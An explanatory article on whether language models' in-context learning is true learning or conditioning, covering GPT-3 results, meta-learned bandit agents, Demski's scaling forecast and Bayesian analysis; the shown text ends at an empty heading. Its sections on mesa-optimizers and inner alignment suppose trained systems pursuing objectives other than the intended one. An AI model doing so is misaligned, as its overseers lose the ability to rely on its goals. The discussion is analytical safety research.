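# General-Purpose Learning Algorithms and Very Good Conditional Models: Why the Boundary Is Blurred and What Scaling Does to It

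## What is a learning algorithm, and what is a conditional model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in the beginning of a passage and gives a probability for each way the passage might continue. If a user opens the passage with a few worked examples of a task, the model usually does the task better, although nothing stored in the model has changed. Some researchers attribute this improvement to a learning algorithm inside the model, meaning a procedure that takes in data about a task and predicts better the more data it gets. Others regard the model as only a conditional model, which gives the probability of what comes next given what came before. On this view, worked examples are just very informative preceding text. Since 2020, people in machine learning and AI safety have argued about how much these views differ and whether making models larger pushes them toward general-purpose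 learning.

### Predicting the next item

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In a language model the calculation starts from a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ends in a probability for every token that could come next. During training the network processes real text. At each position the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then shifts the weights by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made that token more probable. This method of adjustment is gradient descent. The penalty at each position is

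−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the vertical bar means "given". With natural logarithms, a token to which the network gave probability 1/2 costs 0.69, and a token to which it gave 1/100 costs 4.6. Training brings the average cost down. Nothing in the method depends on text, and engineers can apply it equally well to the notes of a melody or the moves of a chess game.

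When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so every user runs the same calculation. Two users get different answers only because they enter different text or because the program picks at random among the likely continuations.

The context, which appears to the right of the bar in the formula, is all the text so far in the current input. Conditioning on the context means letting it determine the probabilities. After the words "they pulled the boat up onto the", a model might put most of its probability on "beach". If a page about a river is added before those words, "bank" becomes more probable and "beach" less so, although the weights are unchanged. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, and the next user starts from the same weights.

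### What counts as learning

It would be easy to define learning as a change in the weights, and then the dispute would be over before it started. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, use a more permissive definition that leaves open where the learning happens. They begin with functions of this form:

({(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}, x′) → y′

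The left side contains a set of N examples, each pairing an input x with its correct output y, plus a new input x′, the query. The right side is y′, the function's answer to the query.

Many functions of this form learn nothing. For example, a function could ignore the examples and always answer "seven", or look up a stored answer to x′ in a table. Kirsch and colleagues count a function as a learning algorithm only if its answers improve as the set of examples grows. Even a simple procedure with no weights can meet this standard. Suppose the task is to guess the height of the next person through a door, and the procedure answers with the average height of everyone measured so far. Its guesses tend to get better over the first few dozen people, so it learns.

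The definition concerns only behavior and does not specify how many tasks the improvement has to cover. The averaging procedure fails at nearly every task, so Kirsch and colleagues add a further term. They call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it learns on a wide range of possible tasks, including different collections of images such as handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small color photographs. Gradient descent meets that standard, since an engineer can apply it to any of these collections and get a working classifier. But they don't say how many tasks count as "wide", and it is hard to see what number they could give, which causes some of the later difficulty in drawing boundaries.

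The same researchers point out that a network could pass the test for learning even if reading examples improved its performance only on tasks very similar to those in its training. They call this task identification, because the examples serve to establish which of several familiar tasks the user wants. The improvement is real and measurable, but the network already had the skill and used the examples only to determine when to apply it.

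### Learning to learn, and the prefix "mesa-"

People usually design learning algorithms by hand, but in meta-learning an outer training process finds one. The outer process used by Kirsch and colleagues draws a task at random, shows the network the task's examples one after another, and has it predict each answer from the examples that came before. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total error and repeats this with other tasks. One way to lower the error across many tasks is to use the examples well, and the outer process can find a procedure for doing this that nobody wrote down. After training, the weights stay fixed, and this inner procedure runs each time the network reads a new set of examples.

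Earlier meta-learning systems were trained to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability while training only to predict the next token, as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab stresses. Nobody arranges the tasks for them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, suggests that ordinary text already provides some of this structure, since a single document sometimes repeats the same small task several times, as a glossary or a list of corrected misspellings would. The paper calls the whole arrangement meta-learning and its inner loop in-context learning. The second term is still used, but according to *Nested Learning* (2025), later researchers formalized it in a way that covered only transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, trained on next-token prediction. For the question of learning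 versus conditioning, the broad sense is the useful one: improvement on a task from information in the context, with frozen weights.

Writers on AI safety have a separate vocabulary for what training produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues took the prefix "mesa-" from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta". They call the ordinary training process the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues worried that this inner objective might differ from the one used in training. A mesa-learner, in the strict sense, is a trained model that carries out a general-purpose learning algorithm.

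The two mesa- terms are easy to confuse but should be kept separate, because a system can learn without searching, as the height-guessing average does. The terms also call for different kinds of evidence. Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and that behavior alone cannot establish it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does not optimize anything; its designer did the optimizing. Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm by how its answers change as examples accumulate, so an observer could in principle check for one without examining the network's internals.

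### What GPT-3 did with examples

GPT-3 is long out of date as a product, but it made the question hard to avoid. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, froze its 175 billion weights, and tested it under three conditions. In the first, the model got only a plain-language instruction, and in the second it also got one demonstration. In the third, called "few-shot", it got as many demonstrations as would fit in its 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

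| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| SAT analogies (multiple choice) | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing indicates that the answer should be exactly one word and end the sentence, so the model spreads its probability over other reasonable continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the requirement clear. The model did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because, as Brown and colleagues suggest, the models need several examples to recognize the pattern. It is much more natural to say that the examples conveyed what the test was than that they taught the model to understand passages.

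GPT-3's results on WebQuestions are similar, but the gain is larger. Accuracy nearly tripled when the prompt included examples, even though examples drawn from other questions do not normally contain the answer to the one being asked, so the facts had to be in the weights already. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of what GPT-3 had seen, and that the examples helped it adapt. A large gain from examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has acquired a new skill.

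They also devised tests, meant to be unlike anything in the training text, in which the model had to recover a distorted word. With 100 examples in the context, GPT-3 removed random punctuation from inside words 66.9% of the time and undid a rotation of the letters 38.6% of the time. It solved 40.2% of anagrams in which the first two and last two letters stayed in place, and 15.1% when only the first and last did. It could not recover words spelled backwards. With one example, performance dropped by half or more, and with none the model could rarely do any of the tasks. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", but said they could not confirm that the tasks were absent from the training text.

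That admission matters because WebQuestions shows that a model can fail without examples even when it already has the relevant material. They did search for overlaps between the training text and the reversed-word and anagram tests, and most of what they found was trivial, such as palindromes. This supports their case somewhat, although a search for matching word pairs would miss a page of anagram puzzles with the solutions printed at the bottom.

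"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is more cautious than its title might suggest about whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns seen in training. In a footnote, it defines "meta-learning" to cover both. It lists the ambiguity among GPT-3's limitations and describes the possibilities as a spectrum. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations of exactly the kind used in the test. Further along, the model recognizes a known task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from scratch. The paper argues that GPT-3's place on the spectrum probably varies by task, since translation must come from training, while unscrambling words or using an invented word looks more like new learning. It adds that even for humans, it is unclear how much anyone learns from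 scratch.

### One prompt, two descriptions

An everyday prompt shows why the ambiguity is so hard to remove. Suppose a user types:

France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →

A competent model will put most of its probability on "Lima". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested several downloadable models on this kind of task in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. GPT-J gave the capital 19% of the time when the context held only a country and an arrow, and 80% of the time when examples came first. For the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, the figures were 17% and 86%.

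We can describe this as learning, with the three pairs as a small training set, "Peru" as the query, and "Lima" as the answer. The answers get better when the examples are there, so the model meets Kirsch and colleagues' criterion for a learning algorithm, at least on this task. Hendel and colleagues also use the term "learning algorithm" for what turns the examples into a rule, which the model then applies to the query. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models learn how to solve new problems from demonstrations in the prompt.

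The same behavior can be described as conditioning, which doesn't require the model to learn anything from the examples. A bare "Peru →" could come from a list of currencies, a flight timetable or a table of football results, so the probability of "Lima" is modest. But text that has just paired three countries with their capitals almost always continues the same way. A model trained on enough text will reflect this, and the three pairs only change which part of what it has already absorbed it draws on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context learning this way, with the user's examples conditioning the model to activate the right part of the knowledge in its parameters.

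One formula covers both accounts. *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (2025) first introduces in-context learning as learning from a few examples without updating any parameter, and then writes it as the estimation of a conditional probability. In the notation used above, this is

p(y′ | (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x′)

For the capitals prompt, the examples are the three pairs, x′ is "Peru", and "Lima" is the value of y′ that should get the highest probability. Two people can agree on every probability the model produces even if one calls it a learner and the other calls it a conditional model.

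The capitals task seems like conditioning, because the model couldn't have learned the capital of Peru from examples about France, Japan and Kenya. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) pairs this task with another in which the model sees strings of random letters, each followed by 0 or 1, and has to work out that strings shorter than six characters get 0 and the rest get 1. LLaMA's accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations on both tasks. The rule about string length is arbitrary, so "learning" seems the better word for picking it up, even though the formula has not changed. But a skeptic can reply that sorting by length is already a familiar idea and that the examples only singled it out.

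Definitions alone will not settle whether in-context learning counts as a learning algorithm. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that it fits the mathematical definition of learning, but that a full account of it needs experiments. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) conclude from their own experiments that it goes beyond memorizing the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm, which still leaves a wide range of possibilities.

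One description can be better than the other only if the two lead to different expectations. We would expect a general-purpose learner to keep improving with examples even when the task is unlike anything in its training, but a good conditional model of familiar text to stop improving somewhere near the edge of what is familiar. How far from its training can a given model still learn, and does anything inside the network correspond to this difference?

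## How does the argument go from a blurred boundary to a forecast about scaling?

In August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published an essay that took both descriptions seriously. He thought that a general-purpose learning algorithm differs from a very good conditional model, but that intermediate cases are very hard to classify. Because of that difficulty, he forecast that as developers scale up their methods, the systems they train will keep moving toward powerful mesa-learners. He covered the step from the blurred boundary to the forecast in about a sentence, and it is the most disputable part of the essay.

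### Agents that kept improving with frozen weights

Demski was responding to a post about Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind. In an interview, Botvinick had described what happened when his group applied reinforcement learning to recurrent networks. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its weights to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and passes some of its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the input, to the next step, so it can remember earlier inputs without any change to its weights.

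The group trained these agents on families of related tasks, including the two-armed bandit. In this task, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward with a probability the agent doesn't know. The probabilities change with each new round of choices, so remembering which lever was better in the last round doesn't help. A good player tries both for a while and then mostly pulls the better one. In a 2018 paper that Botvinick discussed, Wang and colleagues reported that their agents kept improving at such tasks after the weights were fixed.

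In one experiment the odds alternated between stable and volatile periods. People who play such a game change how strongly they react to each result. A simple rule for keeping track of a lever shows what that means:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The number α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.5 and the lever pays out 1, an α of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.55 and an α of 0.5 raises it to 0.75. A high α works better when the odds change often, because old results soon go out of date. Wang and colleagues' agents varied their effective learning rate much as people do. Their weights were no longer changing, so the adjustment must have happened in the activations.

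*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on agents of this kind, reports that the trained network runs its own learning algorithm, separate from the one that adjusted its weights. The two algorithms can differ in how they explore and how fast they update. *RL²* (2016), a parallel paper, reports agents that performed nearly as well on new bandit problems as human-designed algorithms with mathematical guarantees.

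The post's author found this alarming. Botvinick's group had not set out to build a learner that produces learners, and they believed that it would happen whenever reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks. The author took this as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimizers. But Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that GPT-3 also improved with frozen weights. Demski wondered why people found this ominous in a game-playing agent but not in a text predictor. He suspected that text prediction merely sounds more harmless, and saw no reason why either system's inner learner should be more agent-like than the other's.

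Unlike a recurrent network, GPT-3 carries nothing from one token to the next except the text. Demski answered that at every step it can rebuild whatever it has learned from the context. One commenter tried to construct a game where this would fail, in which a player must announce a scrambled version of a secret random number and reveal the number later. A recurrent network can keep the number in its activations, but a transformer has only the scrambled version, which it cannot practically unscramble. The commenter soon conceded that this was not a big problem, because adding random bits to the input lets the transformer recompute the number. So the lack of recurrence does not rule out a learner inside GPT-3.

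### A weather forecaster that starts to look like a learner

Demski then asked whether improvement with frozen weights needs any special explanation. He imagined a network that predicts the weather, then imagined the weather becoming more complicated in steps.

At first it is usually sunny, and rain always lasts exactly two days. A network trained on the weather records will predict a second rainy day after the first. This is hard to call learning from the first rainy day, because the network already had the rule and only needed evidence that it applied.

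In the next example, rain and sun come in streaks of no fixed length, so each kind of day makes another like it more probable. Using invented numbers, rain follows rain 70% of the time and follows sun 10% of the time, so a quarter of all days are rainy. On a rainy day, a predictor without information about the previous day gets a penalty of −log 0.25, or 1.39. If the previous day was also rainy and the predictor uses that information, the penalty falls to −log 0.7, or 0.36. Someone could truthfully report that the network improves at the "rainy-day task" after a single example, although it has stored only two probabilities.

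Now suppose the chance of more rain depends on the length of the streak, and is 60% after one rainy day, 75% after two and 85% after three. The penalty for the next rainy day then falls from 0.51 to 0.29 to 0.16 as the network reads more rainy days. A list of three probabilities is therefore enough to produce the kind of learning curve Kirsch and colleagues ask for.

Finally, Demski let the rules change over time. Rain and sun alternate for a while, and later the length of a streak stops mattering. Later still, long streaks become more likely to end, or the weather repeats a pattern such as two days of rain and one of sun. After two rainy days, the right forecast is sun if the repeating pattern holds and rain if streaks tend to last, and only older records can show which rule applies. The network has to infer the current rules from the context and revise that inference when they change. Demski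 thought that such a predictor starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Yet it may still be only a very good model of the weather, with no second model inside it.

He did allow that something could change with enough variety, because training might find one general way of adapting more easily than it could learn every specific thing to adapt to. This is plausible because a table with a separate forecast for every possible run of the last ten days needs 1,024 entries, and one for the last thirty days needs over a billion. A procedure that checks which simple rule has fitted recently could be much shorter.

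In this example the weather gets more varied at every step, and the size of the network plays no part. A network ten times as large, trained on the first kind of weather, would still learn only that rain lasts two days. So the example supports a claim about varied data more directly than one about scale. It bears on scaling mainly because developers have tended to train larger language models on more text, which usually contains more kinds of pattern.

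### What Demski meant by a mesa-learner, and why it mattered to him

Demski's hard case was GPT-3 writing a literary parody of Harry Potter. This looks like learning, because the task is new and the model has seen very little of what the user wants. But the model also relies on a great deal of prior knowledge, and Demski noted that with its weights frozen, it could not learn to do the same thing in an alien language. That test is severe, since a human writer could not do it from a short demonstration either.

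The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 only locates tasks it already knows. Demski took no firm position on GPT-3, but he leaned toward thinking the distinction is meaningful. He wanted to reserve the word "mesa-learner" for inner algorithms that can exploit very general regularities. A system that only detects many kinds of local regularities would not qualify, however good its predictions were. He said he had no idea whether the bandit agents qualified.

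Inner learners look like poor candidates for general-purpose learning algorithms. According to *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the inner procedure is fitted to the statistics of the training tasks, which lets it adapt quickly to a new task of the same kind. Gwern made a similar point about Dactyl, a system in which a network learns to turn a cube with a robot hand. The network adjusts to an unfamiliar hand in far fewer tries than the outer training algorithm would need, because it is specialized for hands. It would be useless for the video game Dota 2, although the outer algorithm could train a network for that as well. If inner learners are good because they are narrow, that weakens the case for forecasting general-purpose ones.

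In the comments, Demski explained why it matters where a system falls between the extremes. The training set heavily constrains the behavior of a model that only locates tasks. A model that learns on the fly is less constrained, so it has more room to competently pursue a goal nobody intended. He based this on the intuition that extrapolating beyond known cases is riskier than filling in between them.

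A commenter on the Botvinick post had a related worry that developers may consider a system safe because it lacks some ability, when it could acquire that ability during use. The commenter also doubted that restricting a system to task location would help much, since people may misjudge what it can already do. This seems right, and it weakens the link between learning and danger. A language model's training text describes many frauds, so the model could help with one just by locating a familiar task.

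### The argument in steps

Demski did not set out his argument formally, but it can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. Several kinds of network get better at tasks from what they observe, with frozen weights.
2. A conditional model can do this too, and the more varied the patterns in its data, the more it behaves like a general-purpose learner.
3. A general-purpose learner is still different from a very good conditional model, but there is no clear boundary between them.
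4. Training at larger scale moves systems toward the general-purpose end.
5. So further scaling will produce powerful mesa-learners.
6. Powerful mesa-learners are mesa-optimizers, so scaling will produce those too.

The forecast depends on step 4, for which Demski gave no separate argument. He wrote that the fuzziness of the boundary made him think a wide variety of methods would "continue" along the spectrum, which assumes they were already moving along it. In the comments he added that he saw no reason to expect the climb to stop. That is a reasonable attitude toward a measured trend, but nobody had measured this one at that point.

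A blurred boundary does not by itself imply that scaling will move a network across it. In one of the replies, a commenter supported the idea of a continuous spectrum by comparing the distinction to the one between warm and hot water, rather than the one between water and ice. But water gets hotter only if something heats it, however vague the line between warm and hot. In a network, the training penalty would have to drive the change, so learning more generally would have to lower the penalty by more than any narrower improvement the same network could make. Whether it does depends on the data and the available alternatives, and there are considerations on both sides.

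The blurred boundary still weakens one reason to expect scaling to stall. If general learning were sharply different from conditioning, we could reasonably expect systems to improve up to the boundary and get stuck, because gradient descent changes the weights by tiny amounts and might never find a mechanism that is useless until it is complete. A series of useful intermediate systems would remove that worry.

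The boundary can be vague in our descriptions even if training has no easy path to follow. People may disagree about how to classify a Harry Potter parody only because "learning" is a loose word. Their disagreement does not show that each small change on the way to a general learner lowers the penalty. The weather example gives somewhat better support because it describes a working predictor at every stage, although each predictor suits a different kind of weather.

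Even if step 4 is true, it does not establish how fast systems move toward general learning or how far they get. Scaling could bring each new model closer by smaller and smaller amounts without ever producing a powerful mesa-learner.

The last step, from learners to optimizers, appears only in a parenthesis at the end of the essay, just after Demski argues that a predictor can adapt to many kinds of weather without containing anything that optimizes. However, he uses "optimization" more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues do. In *Selection vs Control*, he also applies the word to systems that steer toward a result without searching among options, such as thermostats. This broader usage makes the step easier to defend but the conclusion less specific, because "mesa-optimizer" then covers systems that never compare plans.

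### How much the bandit result was worth

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, argued in comments on both posts that the bandit result should not change anyone's mind. An agent cannot see which lever is better, so the best policy has to depend on earlier payouts, and reinforcement learning tends to find something close to the best policy. Anyone who knows both facts would predict that the agent will explore first and then settle on the better lever. Shah compared it to an agent playing the video game Pong, which checks the ball's position before moving. He suggested that people speak of "learning" in the bandit case because AI researchers have long studied bandit problems and call the solutions learning algorithms.

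A network needs to track very little to improve in this way. When the odds are fixed, a player with two levers needs only four running totals, the pulls and the wins for each lever. A network that holds those totals in its activations will get better during a round while its weights stay the same. Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, proposed an even cruder rule for a version with pictures instead of levers. 90% of the time, the player chooses the picture that has earned the most in the last ten steps, and otherwise chooses at random. Gwern replied that researchers had evidence of a better method, in which activations track the summary of past results that an ideal player would use. Shah's point still holds, because he would expect good training to bring a network close to ideal play.

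The general rule for weighing evidence shows why he thought the result was worth so little. Let H be the hypothesis that training tends strongly to produce mesa-learners in Demski's strict sense. Then

odds of H afterward = odds of H before × P(result if H is true) / P(result if H is false)

If agents would improve at bandit tasks with probability 0.95 whether or not H is true, the fraction equals 1 and the odds on H do not change.

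Shah accepted both "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm" as reasonable descriptions of what the agents do. He said he could not imagine how an intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning could fail to learn while running, a stronger expectation than Demski's. He objected that readers were treating an expected result as news. He also thought the result was almost no evidence that the weights encode a search, because the experiments showed only what a good policy does.

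Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, agreed that the result was not new evidence for them. He gave a related reason to expect the result: the outer algorithm can use an action's outcome only after the agent has acted, so if acting well requires adjusting first, the network has to make that adjustment itself.

The Botvinick post's author objected that the researchers had seemed surprised by the result, and that most of them had published in machine learning before. Shah accepted this as evidence against his claim that the result was obvious, but it does little to weaken his main point. Playing new bandits well is exactly what the training rewarded, so it is weak evidence of general-purpose learning. Improvement on tasks far outside the training family would have been much stronger evidence, because a policy can be ideal for bandits without improving on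 those tasks.

Demski replied that he mostly agreed with Shah. He admitted that he had not read the paper to see exactly what the agents did, and he revised his essay to say that the evidence was small, but he kept his conclusion. Thinking about the spectrum had led him to expect inner alignment problems, in which a trained system pursues something other than its training objective. He had previously thought of them as a black swan, a rare event that nobody sees coming. He saw some good news in the change, since problems that arise in moderately capable systems might leave time for countermeasures. After the revision, the forecast rests almost entirely on the conceptual argument, which makes the lack of support for step 4 more serious.

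### Whether one scale is enough

The commenter who brought up warm water also asked whether human reasoning is a general-purpose learning algorithm. The commenter had heard, but not checked, that neural networks can overtake human understanding in areas such as DNA and materials science with less computation than people have had. Perhaps gradient descent is the general learner, and human reasoning is only a very good conditional model. If so, people are not general-purpose learners in Demski's strict sense, and a system could be as adaptable and as hard to predict as a person without being a mesa-learner. It would then be more useful to ask how general a system's learning is than whether it counts as one.

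But water has a temperature, a single number that a thermometer can read, and it is doubtful that generality can be measured the same way. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose a spectrum that is much wider than Demski's and has several dimensions. They suggest that training will produce some kind of in-context learning whenever context helps with later predictions or actions. To make this precise, they compare the best policy that can use everything observed so far with the best policy that knows only the current observation and the time. Context helps if

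E[L(π*(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π*(oₜ, t))]

Here o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to time t, π* is the best policy given the information in parentheses, L is the penalty, and E is the average over all sequences in the training data. The policy on the right is given the time so that reciting one fixed sequence does not count as using context. The bandit task easily meets this condition. Suppose one lever, chosen at random, pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%. A player with no record of earlier payouts wins half the time, while a player who remembers them can win close to 90% of the time.

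The simplest task that passes is a memory test in which the model has to reproduce a pattern after a delay. A model can learn to do this even with patterns that weren't in its training data. Subject-verb agreement also passes. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the model has to connect "feed" to "boys", despite the singular name in between. A harder task is working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Here "it" is the trophy, but it would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". Learning from worked examples, following instructions and extending a series of measurements are more complex still. In one experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, language models read several related tasks in a row and learned the later ones faster.

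They acknowledge that so broad a definition may seem to make the term empty. Even the weather network with three stored probabilities would count, because today's rain alone does not show how long the streak has lasted. On this definition step 1 of Demski's argument is true of nearly every sequence model, so it cannot help us tell which ones are on their way to general learning. Lampinen and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how widely each kind of in-context learning generalizes, and they separate several questions that a single scale would run together:

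- Can the model learn a task that is really new, as opposed to recovering one from its training?
- Can it learn the same task from different kinds of material, such as examples, instructions or an explanation?
- Can it apply what it has learned in a new way, for instance by using a rule about whole numbers on fractions, or by writing the rule out as code?

A model might do well on one kind of in-context learning and badly on another. If one model could work out an invented rule from fifty examples but not follow a written statement of it, and another could do the reverse, it would not be obvious which was further along. Progress in one kind might also interfere with another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models sometimes ignore examples with deliberately swapped labels, if the labels' usual associations interfere with the rule in the prompt.

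They also warn that training on suitable sequences does not guarantee in-context learning that generalizes. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, adapts to context in a basic way, but its learning does not generalize in any interesting sense. More capable networks may take shortcuts, or memorize their training tasks when that is enough to do well. How general the learning becomes depends on the data, the network's built-in tendencies, and whether training lasts long enough. So step 4 probably fails for some methods that developers might scale up, though it could hold for large transformers trained on sufficiently varied text.

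The question about new tasks is the most important of these for Demski's purposes, because he was worried about behavior that the training set does not constrain. His forecast could be restated as a claim that larger training runs produce models that can learn tasks further from anything in their training. That version is narrower and easier to test, but some improvements are not evidence for it. For example, a new model that can pick up familiar tasks from more kinds of prompt than its predecessor is more flexible, but not necessarily better at learning something new.

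## Why can every learner be written as a conditional model, and what difference is left?

Any procedure that gives probabilities for the next observation, based on the observations so far, is already a conditional model. The chain rule of probability turns its successive forecasts into a probability for every possible sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The procedure is a conditional model however it arrives at its forecasts. An engineer could train a new network by gradient descent on the examples in a prompt, then use that network to answer the query. From the outside, the whole system would still be a conditional model, so the fact that a system only conditions on its context is no evidence that it doesn't learn. Less obviously, if the context doesn't state the task, a conditional model can predict well only by behaving as if it were working the task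 out.

### Prediction as belief about the task

Suppose each sequence comes from one of several tasks. The definition of conditional probability gives

p(next | context) = p(context, next) / p(context)

Any of the tasks could have produced the context and the next item, so the numerator is a sum over tasks:

p(context, next) = Σ p(task) p(context | task) p(next | task, context)

Here p(task) is the prior, the weight on each task before any example has appeared. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the weight on each task after the context:

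p(task | context) = p(task) p(context | task) / p(context)

Dividing the sum by p(context) and substituting the posterior leaves

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | task, context) p(task | context)

For coin tosses, the first factor simplifies to p(next | task), because once the coin's bias (its probability of heads) is fixed, earlier tosses carry no information about the next one.

Next-token training rewards a network for computing the left side accurately. The right side describes a procedure that keeps a list of possible tasks, reweights them as evidence comes in, and averages their forecasts. Because the two sides are equal, a network that predicts as well as possible on data from many tasks makes the same forecasts as this procedure. The network doesn't have to store the list or calculate the weights, since other calculations can produce the same numbers.

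The sum also limits how much worse a predictor can do because it doesn't know the task. The probability p(context) is at least as large as any single term p(task) p(context | task). Over a whole sequence, the total log loss of a predictor that averages over tasks is therefore at most −log p(task) higher than that of one that knew the task from the start. With nine equally likely tasks, this difference is at most log 9, or 2.20, however long the sequence gets. There is no such limit for a task the predictor gives zero probability, because −log p(task) is then infinite.

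### From predictions back to beliefs

Some learners never mention tasks or priors. For example, one can forecast a coin by counting:

p(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

The forecast starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 after one head. The rule gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Tails, heads, heads gets 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. In general, a sequence with h heads and t tails has probability h! t! / (h + t + 1)!, so the order doesn't matter. Statisticians call observations exchangeable when every reordering has the same probability.

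Around 1930 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable predictions always conceal a prior. If a sequence of yes-or-no observations can go on forever and is exchangeable at every length, there is a distribution π over biases θ for which

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dπ(θ)

where h is the number of heads in n tosses. This is the sum over tasks again, with an integral because the biases form a continuum. For other kinds of observation, the theorem holds under what Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call "mild regularity conditions". For the counting rule, π is uniform. Someone who uses the rule makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who began by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, even if they have never heard of priors.

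Both conditions matter. If you draw both balls from a bag holding one red and one black, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but the sequence can't continue past two draws. No mixture of biases reproduces these probabilities, because any bias between 0 and 1 leaves some chance of two reds, and a bias of 0 or 1 always gives two balls of the same color.

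The theorem also excludes learners that are sensitive to the order of results. For example, the rule for tracking a lever moves an estimate part of the way toward each new result. If we apply it to a coin, with α = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0.5, it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.047 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.078. The rule learns and defines a conditional model that suits a coin whose bias changes, but no prior over coins with fixed biases would produce its forecasts.

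### Where a short list and a broad prior come apart

The table compares the counting rule's probability of heads on the next toss with those of two predictors that use short lists of coins. The two-coin model allows only for biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the nine-coin model for 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Each model starts with equal weight on every coin in its list.

| Tosses so far | Two-coin model | Nine-coin model | Counting rule |
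|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.680 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.800 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 6,500 heads in 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.601 | 0.650 |

In the two-coin model, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 4²⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one. A coin of bias 0.8 would almost never give as few as 60 heads in 100 tosses, but the model assigns nearly all its probability to that coin because the only alternative fits far worse.

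After the same tosses, the nine-coin model has 81% of its weight on 0.6, 11% on 0.5 and 8% on 0.7, which average to 0.598. The counting rule gives 61/102, also 0.598. Their longer forecasts nearly agree too. The nine-coin model gives ten heads in a row a probability of 0.74%, and the counting rule gives 0.77%. Someone who assumed a fixed bias of 0.598 would get 0.59%. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) explains that a forecast of one toss depends only on the average of the posterior, whereas a forecast of a run depends on its whole shape. So after 100 tosses, an observer would struggle to tell the nine-coin model from the counting rule, even by comparing their forecasts of runs.

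After 6,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, the nine-coin model's closest options are 0.6 and 0.7, and the data favor 0.6 by about 135 to 1. More tosses at the same rate will only make the model more certain of 0.6. Its updates are correct, but it can't reach 0.65 because that value isn't one of its nine options.

Over those 10,000 tosses, the nine-coin model's total penalty, in natural logs, is about 55 higher than that of a forecaster who says 0.65 every time, while the counting rule's is about 4.4 higher. If 6,000 of the tosses had been heads and the forecaster had said 0.6 every time, the difference would be 2.2 for the nine-coin model and still 4.4 for the counting rule, so the broader learner does slightly worse when the coin is on the list.

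This complicates any forecast that better training leads to more general learning. If the training data contain only those nine coins, the nine-coin model has the lowest possible penalty, and perfect training would produce it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks come to resemble the memorizing predictor, which is ideal for the training tasks alone, or the generalizing predictor, which is ideal for the wider family.

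### From coins to documents, and to every computable pattern

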